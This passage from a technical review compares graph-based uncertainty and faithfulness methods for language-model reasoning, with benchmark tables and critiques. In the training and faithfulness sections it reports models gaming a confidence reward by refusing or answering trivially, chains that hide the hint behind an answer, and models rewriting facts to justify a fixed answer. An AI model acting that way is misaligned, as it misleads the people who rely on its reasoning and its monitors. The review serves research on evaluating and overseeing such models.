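| Semantic entropy | 52.7 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 52.8 | 56.4 |
| Best competitor, as published | 65.4 | 63.5 | 76.7 | 61.0 | 68.5 |
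| Best competitor, sign reversed | 74.6 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 64.1 | 73.7 |

With the signs reversed, propagation still leads in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but its average lead falls from 13 points to about 5. This correction always favors the competitors, but it doesn't make all of them reliable. Another version of degree has an AUROC of 33% on GSM8K and 76% on AMC, so with either sign it fails badly on one of the two datasets.

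Propagation's lead over Topo-UQ is much more secure. Topo-UQ's two measures agree, and the lead is 18 to 33 points with Qwen3-4B.

### The missing vote

The 45 methods don't include the share of chains that end in the same answer, or any of the route scores. Semantic entropy and degree could have served as substitutes for a vote if they had compared final answers, but they apparently compared whole written solutions. One of the 45 methods counts groups of responses with the same meaning. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B, its AUROC was exactly 50% in all 1,000 resamples, so it must have given every question the same count. That would be very unlikely if it had grouped only the ten final answers to each of the 500 problems.

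A vote is a strong baseline on these tasks. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) compared it with verbalized confidence and perplexity (a measure based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote) on GSM8K, MATH and a set of factual questions, and the vote had the best AUROC, ECE and Brier score on all three.

Results from other models allow a rough comparison with GUT. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models. On GSM8K, the vote share had an AUROC of 63.3% with two samples, 68.2% with five and 70.7% with eight. GUT's 84% to 87% with the three larger Qwen3 models is well above that. But averaging the vote share with the model's stated confidence gave Del and colleagues 82.4% from eight samples, without any graph.

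GUT has no visible advantage on MATH-500. Its propagation score reached 76% to 81%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the vote reached 75% and 79%, and PathWeight reached 82% and 84%. Those tests used older models, so we can't tell from these numbers which method is better.

A comparison with response length is also missing. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), length alone predicted whether Qwen3-14B had answered a GSM8K problem correctly, with an AUROC of 84.9%. This is about the same as GUT's result for smaller models in the same family. Token entropy reached only 71% to 72%, and combining it with length did not improve the prediction. Length was not a useful predictor on factual questions.

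GUT's token limits may make length matter even more. Liang and colleagues allowed 1,536 tokens per response on MATH-500, and Qwen3-8B got only 64.2% right, while Althoubi's reasoning models reached about 95%. A chain that runs out of tokens has no proper final answer, so it may add an extra end node to the graph on the same questions where the scored response runs out and is marked wrong.

### Graph shape or token probability

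The ablations suggest that token probabilities contribute little to the propagation score, the best of the scores. Its performance dropped only slightly when Liang and colleagues removed the step uncertainties, but a great deal when they left the steps unmerged. The width and height scores needed both the step uncertainties and the merging.

We'd expect this result from the formula. Without merging, every graph has ten separate chains with ten separate answers, so the score can't reflect whether the answers agree. However, the ablation removes the merging of steps and the merging of answers at the same time. The paper doesn't include a version that merges only the answers, which would show whether the graph of intermediate steps adds anything.

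The researchers also replaced the strict merging rule with one that merges steps if either entails the other, and then with one that merges any steps that don't contradict each other. Performance barely changed, which they take as a sign of robustness. But the loosest rule can merge unrelated steps, so this result also raises doubt about whether the score depends much on finding steps with the same meaning.

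The paper's worked example also shows a problem with the merging. Qwen3-4B had to expand $(\sqrt2+\sqrt3)^3$ and add three coefficients, and the correct sum is 20. One node in the graph reaches 20, but 20 is missing from the answer nodes, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 23. This may be because the NLI model, which learned from ordinary sentences, treated two bare numbers as equivalent.

The scores also have no common scale across datasets. Qwen3-4B's average propagation score was 1.18 on GSM8K, where it got 84% right, and 0.40 on MATH-500, where it got 54% right. A threshold chosen on one dataset would therefore fail on the other. The paper reports no measure of calibration.

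### Rewarding a model for low uncertainty

GUT's second module trains the model to lower its uncertainty. It uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each question (seven in GUT) and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

The graph score can't serve directly as the reward because each question has only one score. All seven responses would get the same reward, and GRPO learns only from differences within the group. Liang and colleagues say the reason is that merging makes the score non-differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need a differentiable reward.

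They therefore reward each response for low average token uncertainty. This proxy is only loosely related to the graph scores. Averaged over the four models, its correlation with them ranged from 0.14 to 0.36 across the three mathematics datasets, so it accounts for 2% to 13% of their variation. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.54.

The table shows the results on MATH-500 after 60 training steps. "Ordinary GRPO" presumably rewards correct answers.

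| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, ordinary GRPO | Accuracy, GUT reward | Propagation score, ordinary GRPO | Propagation score, GUT reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.0% | 23.4% | 21.4% | +2.6% | −22.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 43.0% | −2.1% | −8.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8% | 61.0% | 57.0% | 0.0% | −20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 66.6% | 64.8% | +4.2% | −4.2% |

Across all five datasets, the GUT reward lowered the graph scores by an average of 14% and raised accuracy by 1.9 points. Ordinary GRPO gave higher accuracy in 18 of the 20 comparisons.

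Uncertainty and accuracy did not always change together. Ordinary training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 7 points without changing its average propagation score. On AMC, the GUT reward cut the smallest model's propagation score by 27%, while its accuracy stayed at 9.1%.

### Whether the training spoils the score

If the score falls equally for right and wrong answers, it still ranks them as before. It becomes less informative if training instead makes the model more certain of its mistakes. Liang and colleagues didn't measure AUROC again after training, so their experiments don't show whether the score became less informative.

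A related paper, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), gives good reason for concern. It studies rewards that come only from the model's own certainty or from agreement among its responses. It shows mathematically that such rewards sharpen the preferences the model already has, which improves accuracy if the model's initial confidence matches correctness and makes training fail badly if it doesn't. In the experiments, every such method brought early gains and then collapsed. The timing depended on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, not on engineering choices.

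One of the rewards they cover is *self-certainty*, the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's own distribution. As printed, GUT's reward equals self-certainty plus a constant, and adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect GRPO training. The two rewards should therefore behave alike, and 60 steps may be too few to reach the collapse, though He and colleagues found that training on small datasets avoided it.

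*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) examines how the collapse happens when a model trains on its own majority answers. Each round of training reinforced earlier mistakes, so the accuracy of those answers fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. Leaving out the wrong majority answers kept training stable, which suggests that reinforced errors were the main cause, but this fix requires knowing which answers are wrong.

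A model can also get a high confidence reward by avoiding the task. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trained a model first for correctness and then only on a confidence objective. The reward rose while responses got shorter, and the model learned to refuse or give trivial answers. GUT penalizes moving too far from the original model, but with a weight of only 0.0005.

Some of the evidence is positive. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), one of the papers GUT builds on, reports accuracy gains across several model families from rewarding low entropy alone. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the gap between the probabilities of competing tokens as a reward, and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. So moderate training of this kind can help, at least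 where the model's confidence was already a fair guide to correctness.

Ordinary training for correctness also affects token probabilities. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that the best strategy under a correctness reward is to put all probability on a single correct response, unless something in the objective preserves variety. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a Llama model gave its own responses higher probabilities after training with GRPO. A safer option is to reward calibration itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a reward term that is highest on average when the model's stated confidence equals its real chance of being right. This improved accuracy and calibration, but it needs questions with known answers.

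GUT's case study shows how a fixed height threshold could stop catching errors after training. Before training, the graph for the $(\sqrt2+\sqrt3)^3$ problem had a height of 18, compared with 8 for a problem the model solved. After training, the model still got the first problem wrong, but the height of its graph had fallen to 10, and that of the solved problem to 5. Flagging every graph taller than 12 would have caught the error before training but missed it afterwards.

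### Agents that act over several turns

GRUET applies the same idea to agents that alternate between reasoning and acting. In each turn, the model writes reasoning steps and an action, such as a command, and the environment returns the result. A run can last dozens of turns and ends in success or failure.

At every turn, GRUET samples 14 continuations from the same history without executing them. It merges reasoning steps using an NLI model, as before. Actions often contain code, so it merges two actions if their embeddings from a code-embedding model have a cosine similarity above 0.7. The propagation score, now with a weight of 0.1, gives the uncertainty of each turn, and the average over all turns gives the uncertainty of the run. A version that needs less computation uses only the first turn.

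Liang and colleagues tested nine Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models on five programming benchmarks. Two come from SWE-bench, where agents try to fix real software problems over about 40 turns. The other three are shorter InterCode tasks involving Python (MBPP), databases (Spider) and shell commands (NL2Bash). The researchers left out the smaller models on SWE-bench because those models solved nothing, and the larger models on InterCode because those models nearly always succeeded.

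The all-turn version had an average AUROC of 75.5% and the first-turn version 66.1%. The best of ten competing methods, semantic entropy averaged over turns, reached 58.4%. Verbalized confidence got 55.7%, and p(true) got 50.1%, which is no better than guessing.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5, first turn | Qwen3.5, all turns | Gemma 4, first turn | Gemma 4, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.4 | 70.1 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
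| SWE-bench Lite | 50.0 | 68.3 | 58.4 | 75.4 |
| InterCode MBPP | 66.1 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
| InterCode Spider | 69.1 | 81.7 | 71.8 | 77.4 |
| InterCode NL2Bash | 78.4 | 82.2 | 72.4 | 79.5 |

The first-turn version is roughly comparable to the full one on some of the short tasks, but it was close to guessing on SWE-bench with Qwen3.5, although the paper describes the two versions as comparable. An agent often starts a 40-turn repair by just looking at the files, so it is unsurprising that the first turn is a poor predictor of the outcome.

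GRUET's lead is large, but it may again come from the end nodes, which are now actions. With a weight of 0.1, they dominate the score even more than answers do in GUT. For Qwen3.5, the results on SWE-bench and MBPP also changed noticeably with the similarity threshold for merging actions. The experiments don't include an obvious control, the share of the 14 alternatives that propose the same action as the agent, averaged over turns. This control would use the same samples and code-embedding model but no reasoning steps.

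## Correct answers reached by flawed steps

A model can make two mistakes on Henry's problem and still answer 25. Suppose it misreads "15 miles before the end" as 15 miles after the first stop, which puts the second stop at mile 35. It then answers the wrong question by calculating how far Henry still has to ride, 60 − 35 = 25 miles. Either mistake alone would give 15, but together they cancel because 60 − (20 + 15) equals 60 − 20 − 15. Changing the numbers in the problem wouldn't reveal the mistakes, since the two expressions would still be equal. A vote gives this chain the same weight as a sound one. If all five chains made both mistakes, self-consistency would be 1.0 and their answer would match the answer key.

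Wrong steps can also be harmless because the answer doesn't depend on them. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must use six facts to judge the claim that the ship TS Leda was not Norwegian. The model concludes that the Leda has powerful steam turbines because some quiet ships have them, which doesn't follow. A later step uses the stated fact that the Leda was Norwegian, which is enough on its own to show that the claim is false.

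On some tasks, reasoning chains with flawed steps often reach correct answers. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, 49.5% of the chains with at least one step that strayed from the text still reached the correct answer. The flaws can be minor, though. In *EngTrace* (2025), which covers engineering problems, 175 of the 178 wrong steps behind correct answers were calculation slips. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which six chains passed an automatic check at every step but ended in a wrong answer. The check covered arithmetic and missed errors in how the model set up the problem.

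### Correctness, validity and faithfulness

Papers in this area mix three targets: whether the answer is correct, whether the steps are valid, and whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. The table lists them separately for Henry's problem.

| What the model does | Answer correct? | Steps valid? | Steps reflect the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the two cancelling mistakes and writes them down | yes | no | yes |
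| Recalls 25 from training and writes a textbook solution | yes | yes | no |
| Overlooks the 15 miles, subtracts only 20 and writes that down | no | no | yes |
| Copies a hint that says 40 and invents steps leading to it | no | no | no |

A confidence score should track the first column. Judges and trained verifiers address the second. The third is usually called faithfulness, but the meaning of that term varies. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts a chain as unfaithful if the model wrote the steps to justify an answer it had already chosen, or if the steps have no real connection to the question or the answer. In *GRACE*, a step is faithful if it is true to the supplied text.

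Giving a model the correct answer does little to help it find bad steps. Ling and colleagues asked four models to find errors in mathematical solutions, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Only one of twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, and that difference was tiny.

### GRAPHEVAL and its "causal" graphs

*GRAPHEVAL* (Revalor, Quer and colleagues, 2026) presents an uncertainty score for reasoning that may be unfaithful. For each question, the model writes 20 chains of three to six steps and lists the earlier steps each step directly depends on. GPT-4o then splits the steps into single facts and carries over the dependencies. An embedding model represents the meaning of each fact, and each chain becomes a directed acyclic graph.

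The model itself declares these dependencies, which the paper calls causal, and no one tests whether changing one step would change the next. Revalor and colleagues deliberately keep false dependencies because they are part of the behaviour under study. The splitting also adds errors. In a check of 1,500 graphs, an AI judge rated only 74% of the dependencies in GPT-4o's graphs as correct.

The distance between two graphs starts from an edit distance like Topo-UQ's, divided by the average number of facts (nGED). It also uses $S_{\text{conc}}$, the cosine similarity between the graphs' final facts:

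$$d=1-\bigl[0.4\,S_{\text{conc}}+0.6\,e^{-5\,\text{nGED}^2}\bigr]$$

The *Graph Reasoning Coherence Score* (GRCS) and its uncertainty score use the mean distance $\bar d$ over all pairs of chains:

$$\text{GRCS}=\frac{1}{1+\bar d},\qquad U_{\text{GRCS}}(x)=1-\text{GRCS}$$

For example, two chains with an nGED of 0.18 and a conclusion similarity of 0.98 are 0.10 apart. If every pair were that close, GRCS would be 0.91. GRCS uses the mean distance between chains, which avoids the main flaw in Topo-UQ, whose variance is low even when the chains all differ from one another by the same amount.

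However, the dependencies barely affect the distance. Like Topo-UQ, GRAPHEVAL ignores which nodes an edge joins, and because matching any two edges adds the same amount to the distance, the edge part depends only on the number of edges in each graph. The order graph and the dependency graph of Henry's three steps have two edges each and end in the same step, so GRAPHEVAL doesn't distinguish them, although only one describes the argument. This weakens the claim that the score is sensitive to invalid dependencies.

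Some of the published values don't fit the formula either. Cosine similarity can't fall below −1, so $d$ can't exceed 1.4 and GRCS can't fall below about 0.42. Yet the paper reports averages as low as 0.34 after replacing all of a question's chains with chains from unrelated questions.

Revalor and colleagues compared the score with faithfulness, which they assessed mainly with the early-answering measure from the Topo-UQ experiments. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The benchmarks included StrategyQA (questions with unstated intermediate steps), MedQA (medical exams), GPQA (graduate science) and AIME '26 (30 competition problems). The table gives correlations, and the figure after each slash is for the better of Topo-UQ and CoTA. A more negative correlation is meant to be better.

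| Benchmark | Llama: GRAPHEVAL / baseline | Phi-4: GRAPHEVAL / baseline | DeepSeek: GRAPHEVAL / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.31 / −0.14 | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.15 / −0.40 |
| BoolQ | −0.16 / −0.24 | −0.20 / +0.01 | −0.02 / −0.29 |
| StrategyQA | −0.21 / −0.13 | −0.07 / −0.15 | −0.18 / −0.15 |
| MedQA | −0.28 / −0.19 | −0.24 / −0.22 | −0.11 / −0.08 |
| GPQA | +0.01 / +0.02 | −0.11 / −0.09 | −0.02 / −0.05 |
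| AIME '26 | +0.04 / +0.05 | −0.25 / 0.00 | −0.54 / +0.12 |

GRAPHEVAL beats both baselines in 12 of the 18 cases, but most of the correlations are weak. The median for Llama, the best of the three, is −0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in faithfulness.

The GSM8K and BoolQ comparisons are doubtful. All six Topo-UQ figures match to two decimal places those that Da and colleagues had already published, although that earlier work used a different version of Llama. The figures look copied rather than produced by new runs on the same chains. On the other four benchmarks, GRAPHEVAL beats both baselines in 10 of 12 cases.

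*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises the possibility that measures of how much a model depends on its written reasoning partly reflect accuracy, so a good result on such a measure might not show that the model depends on its reasoning. Revalor and colleagues don't report how well GRCS separates right answers from wrong ones.

They also replaced some chains with near-copies of a single chain. GRCS stayed roughly flat until copies made up about 40% of the sample, then rose to around 0.9. They interpret the flat part as detection of partial repetition, but an unchanged score doesn't indicate that any chains were repeated. As they acknowledge, GRCS can't distinguish sound agreement from one hallucinated argument repeated in every chain.

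### Choosing a chain instead of counting votes

GRAPHEVAL can also select an answer, by picking the chain that is most similar to the others:

$$\text{score}(G_i)=0.8\,\frac{C(G_i)}{\max_j C(G_j)}+0.2\,P(G_i)$$

$C$ is the chain's total similarity to the other chains, like the degree of a response. $P$ is the share of other chains that contain a match for a given fact in the chain, averaged over all its facts, with final facts counted twice.

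In the paper's example, a laptop has 2% battery left, its charger is available, and the user needs to keep working. Two reasoning chains end with plugging in the charger and three end with dimming the screen. A vote picks dimming. The graph method picks the charger because those two chains are nearly identical, while the other three differ from one another. If those three had shared one bad argument, the method would probably have picked dimming too.

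Revalor and colleagues prove that a graph holds at least as much information as the answer inside it. The same is true of any description that includes the answer, such as the answer plus the number of commas in the chain, so the proof doesn't show that the extra information helps to find correct or sound answers.

Compared with a vote, graph selection lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 9.0 on MedQA. It raised Phi-4's accuracy by 2.5 points on BoolQ and 2.0 on MedQA, and improved the DeepSeek model's accuracy on five of the six benchmarks. Revalor and colleagues suggest that Llama's accuracy fell because graph selection filtered out lucky guesses.

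To test this, a human annotator and Gemini 3 Pro examined questions that only one of the two methods got right. They called a chain sound if its premises were true, each later step followed from its declared premises, and the whole chain implied the answer. On average, the chains were sound for 71.8% of the questions that only the graph method got right, compared with 46.9% of those that only the vote got right.

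This doesn't show that the graph method gives more sound answers overall. By this definition a wrong answer can never be sound, so replacing a lucky guess with a wrong answer doesn't add a sound one. On MedQA with Llama, all of the graph method's exclusive wins were sound, but only 40% of the vote's were. The vote led by nine questions out of 100. If it had ten exclusive wins and the graph method had one, the vote would have supplied four extra sound answers and the graph method one. The average also covers two combinations of model and benchmark in which the vote had no exclusive wins, and it is unclear how they were counted.

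For the adversarial test, Revalor and colleagues showed each model its selected chain, told it not to reuse any of that reasoning, and sampled 20 new chains. In an average of 30.6% of cases, accuracy stayed the same but early-answering faithfulness fell. The share ranged from 10.9% for the DeepSeek model to 55.0% for Phi-4, both on StrategyQA. On GPQA, faithfulness fell by at least half in 24.0% of the DeepSeek model's answers.

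Revalor and colleagues conclude that the selected chain is often essential to faithful reasoning, but they didn't try forbidding a randomly chosen chain, which might have had the same effect. The cases where accuracy stayed the same also include answers that were wrong both times. This is probably true of all of Llama's cases on AIME '26, where its majority answers were never right.

### Building a new chain from shared dependencies

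Ling and colleagues' method, CRAFT, repairs reasoning by combining five chains into a *consensus reasoning knowledge graph* and having the model write a new chain from it. CRAFT first removes the 4% to 11% of steps whose vocabulary is unusual for that question. For each remaining step, the model lists the facts and earlier steps that step uses directly. It gives each dependency a confidence from 0 to 1 and leaves out any below 0.3.

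The weight of a dependency $e$ in one chain $S$ combines this confidence with the share of words that the two steps have in common. CRAFT then adds up the weights over the chains that contain the dependency and divides by the total number of chains, $K=5$:

$$W_S(e)=0.7\,\text{conf}(e)+0.3\,\text{overlap}(e),\qquad W(e)=\frac1K\sum_{S\ni e}W_S(e)$$

CRAFT drops dependencies with a combined weight below 0.3. Suppose a dependency has a confidence of 0.9 and a word overlap of 0.2, which gives it a weight of 0.69 in each chain that contains it. If two chains contain it, its combined weight is 0.28 and CRAFT drops it, while a third chain would raise the weight to 0.41, enough to keep it. CRAFT always drops a dependency found in only one chain.

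CRAFT breaks any loop at its weakest edge and sorts the remaining steps so that premises come first. The model then writes the new chain one step at a time. The prompt also contains the majority answer as a hint, so the result doesn't come from the graph alone.

The table compares CRAFT's accuracy with that of a vote among ten chains and that of the best of twelve other methods, on about 500 problems per benchmark. FLD and ProofWriter test logical deduction, and the other two contain competition mathematics. The last two columns show how accuracy changed, in percentage points, in separate runs without the graph or with only one chain.

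| Model and benchmark | Vote | Best other method | CRAFT | Without graph | One chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 78.6 | 78.6 | 83.0 | −3.4 | −4.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, ProofWriter | 87.0 | 94.0 | 96.2 | −6.2 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, Omni-MATH | 48.8 | 48.8 | 55.5 | −9.5 | −6.1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, OlympiadBench | 57.6 | 57.6 | 63.2 | −5.2 | −2.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 89.9 | 90.3 | 89.3 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
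| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, ProofWriter | 61.0 | 68.6 | 86.6 | −3.8 | −2.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Omni-MATH | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.3 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, OlympiadBench | 63.8 | 65.8 | 73.4 | −3.2 | −1.8 |

CRAFT has the highest accuracy in seven of eight cases, and its lead over the best other method is statistically significant in five. Its largest gain was on ProofWriter, where Gemini scored 25.6 points above the vote. Agreement between chains explains little of that gain, because using a single chain lowered the score by only 2.0 points. A more likely cause is an extra pass in which the model tries again to prove the claim and corrects its conclusion. The clearest evidence that the graph helps comes from GPT-5.4-nano on mathematics, where CRAFT doesn't use this pass and removing the graph lowered accuracy by 5.2 and 9.5 points.

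The evidence on step quality is weaker. Ling and colleagues scored the new chains with ROSCOE, a set of automatic measures, and they scored better than ordinary chains on all four reported measures in every case. Two measure grammar and fluency, one detects contradictions with the problem, and the last, called faithfulness, measures how closely the steps match the problem text. CRAFT prompts the model to use the problem's own words, which should raise the faithfulness score whether or not the steps are valid.

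Like the route scores, CRAFT keeps mistakes that most chains share. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can amplify errors on hard problems.

### Whether written steps drive the answer

A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of reasoning should mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open reasoning models. When the hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier research found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases in Young's study gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

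Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it includes. When they sampled 16 chains from a small Gemma model, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's suggestion was close to 90%. Sampling more chains made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or formatting, so incompleteness doesn't explain every omission.

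Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and changed their facts or arguments to fit. By a strict criterion, this affected 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

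Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning steps. Their questions required a series of lookups among invented names. They took the model's internal activations from a run in which one step had a different result and inserted them at the same step of the original run. If the answer depends on that step, it should change to a specific name known in advance. This happened for 76.9% of steps in Qwen3-4B. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% on two-step questions to 30% on six-step ones.

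Simply editing the text of a step changed Qwen3-4B's answer more often, in 88.2% of cases. Revalor and colleagues used such edits as their second test of faithfulness, so they may have overestimated how much the answers depended on the steps. But this result comes from simple lookups and may not carry over to mathematics.

These findings limit what any score computed from text can show. If a hint decided the answer but the chain doesn't mention it, the graph of the chain's steps lacks the deciding premise. If a model settles on an answer first and then writes steps to support it, chains with the same answer may contain similar steps for that reason alone, in which case agreement between the steps adds little evidence beyond the vote on answers.

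### Predicting correctness from unfaithful text

A score can still predict correctness when the text is unfaithful, because prediction requires only a statistical link. Response length predicted correctness well in Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, although a short response doesn't make an answer right. METR, which evaluates AI models, makes a similar argument about monitoring AI systems in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It describes written reasoning as a scratchpad for memory and planning that can be informative without recording every step of the model's thinking.

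*EngTrace* gives some reason to expect a link between sound reasoning and correct answers. Answer correctness predicted experts' judgements of a response's soundness with an AUROC of 97.4%. Where the two are this closely related, a score that reliably detects unsound reasoning would also catch most wrong answers, whatever process produced the text.

Researchers have to test that link directly by comparing scores for right and wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues did this for PathWeight, but the GRAPHEVAL experiments did not, and CRAFT doesn't give its final answer a confidence score. CRAFT's dependency weights can't simply serve as one. In the TS Leda chain, the step about stabilizers uses the claim about turbines, so that dependency should have a confidence near 1 even though the model reached the claim by an invalid inference.

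## Passing confidence along the dependencies between steps

To get a confidence score from dependency edges, a method needs a success probability for each step and a rule for combining those probabilities.

### Combining step probabilities

Suppose a solution has four steps, and each has a 0.9 chance of being right if the steps it uses are right. If the answer needs all four, the chance that it rests on sound reasoning is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. If it needs only two and the others are asides, the chance is 0.9², or 0.81. Order edges can't separate these cases, because they connect every earlier step to the answer. With dependency edges, the product covers only the answer $a$ and its ancestors:

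$$P(\text{sound})=\prod_{v\in \text{Anc}(a)\cup\{a\}}p_v$$

This rule applies when a step needs all of its premises, so alternative routes to an answer need a different one. In Henry's problem, 60 − 20 − 15 and 45 − 20 both depend on reading "15 miles before the end" correctly. Suppose the model has a 0.9 chance of reading it correctly and, if it does, a 0.9 chance of getting each calculation right. If the reading is correct, the chance that at least one calculation is right is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, so the overall chance of a sound route is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89.

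Treating the routes as independent gives each one a confidence of 0.81 and the pair a confidence of 1 − 0.19² ≈ 0.96. This counts the reading as two separate chances to be right, although one misreading would spoil both routes. The error grows with the number of routes. With ten, the true figure is still just under 0.90, while the independent calculation gives almost 1.

Both calculations assume that steps fail independently once their premises are right. That is doubtful when one model writes every step, since a model that confuses distance with speed may do so repeatedly. The calculations also assume that the edges are correct and that someone knows which rule applies. Two edges into a step can mean that it needs both premises or that either is enough, and an ordinary graph doesn't show which.

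Finally, the result is the chance that the route is sound. The chance that the answer is right can be higher, because an unsound route can still lead to the right answer, as when Henry's mistakes cancel and he gets 25. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* gives some idea of how often this happens on factual questions. When nine models answered a fixed series of sub-questions, the final answer was right despite a wrong intermediate one in at least 2% to 7% of cases, depending on the model.

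### Choosing an answer by its success rate

*Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Lian and Li, 2025) uses this kind of arithmetic to choose between answers. Its method, MGRS, first prompts a model to solve the problem in different ways. The main experiments used two such prompts with four samples each, and MGRS kept the samples whose final answers had the highest token probabilities. The model then checks each chain for errors, compares the chains and rewrites the parts where they diverge.

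Next, the model merges similar steps and identifies which steps provide information for which others. Each merged step $v$ gets an estimated success rate $W(v)$. A step with no premises keeps that value, and for the others MGRS computes a cumulative success rate:

$$P(v)=W(v)\Bigl[1-\prod_{u\to v}\bigl(1-P(u)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that at least one premise succeeds, assuming the premises are independent. If several premises come from the same chain, MGRS treats them as jointly necessary and multiplies their success rates first. MGRS then selects the answer with the highest cumulative success rate. GUT's propagation score also passes values forward through a graph, but it uses order edges and adds up uncertainties.

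In Henry's problem, the two calculations are separate premises of the answer, and each has a cumulative rate of 0.81. MGRS would therefore assign the answer a confidence of 0.96 instead of 0.89, even if $W$ were exactly right for every step. Merging makes this overestimate more likely, because several routes often share a merged step.

The success rates of rival answers also don't have to add up to 1. If three separate chains, each with a success rate of 0.5, reach the same answer, that answer gets a rate of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. A different answer reached by a single chain with a rate of 0.8 gets 0.8. These add up to more than 1, so they can't both be probabilities of being right. The shared answer gets the higher rate even though each of its chains is weaker, so the rule works partly as a weighted vote.

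Yang and colleagues don't explain how they estimate $W$, the most important input. If the model rates its own steps, the estimates may have the same faults as verbalized confidence. The table compares accuracy with GPT-4o-mini, in percent. For HotpotQA and LongBench, it gives F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer.

| Benchmark | One chain | Vote among five | Best other method | MGRS |
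|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 78.3 | 81.8 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 90.9 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| BBH (logic, multiple choice) | 78.3 | 83.4 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| MMLU-CF (mixed subjects) | 69.6 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 74.2 |
| HotpotQA | 67.2 | 66.2 | 80.6 | 83.5 |
| LongBench (long documents) | 57.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 69.9 |

MGRS ranks first on all six benchmarks, but much of the gain may come from checking and rewriting the chains. In a separate experiment, leaving out the success rates lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 84.6% on BBH and from 74.7% to 72.9% on MMLU-CF. With 1,000 questions per benchmark, these drops are net losses of 12 and 18 correct answers. The full method's scores differ by about half a point between the two experiments, which is less than either drop, so the success rates probably help a little.

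Some of the other figures conflict. For o3-mini, the text gives MGRS accuracies of 93.2% on MATH and 73.1% on BBH, but the table gives 98.2% and 97.5%. Yang and colleagues also report a perfect score on the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers. They got that score by searching forwards from the numbers and backwards from 24 until the two searches met, so it is not evidence for the formula.

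MGRS computes a cumulative rate for every answer but uses it only to choose an answer. The paper reports neither AUROC nor calibration, so it is unknown whether the rate works as a confidence score.

### How well models identify the dependencies

All this arithmetic depends on having the right edges. *Diagnostic Analysis* tests whether models can supply them, using 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions take two to four linked lookups to answer. For each question, the dataset provides the correct sub-questions, their answers, the supporting paragraphs and the dependencies.

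The prompt instructs the model to list the dependency edges between sub-questions and leave out redundant ones. For example, suppose finding a birthplace requires the director's name, and finding the region requires only the birthplace. The model should not add an edge from the director to the region. It may add one only if the region question also needs the director's name directly.

A redundant edge wouldn't change the result of the product rule, because the director is an ancestor of the region either way. The edge matters more if a method asks the model each sub-question separately and supplies only the answers to its direct premises. An unnecessary edge then adds irrelevant information, and a missing one leaves out something the model needs.

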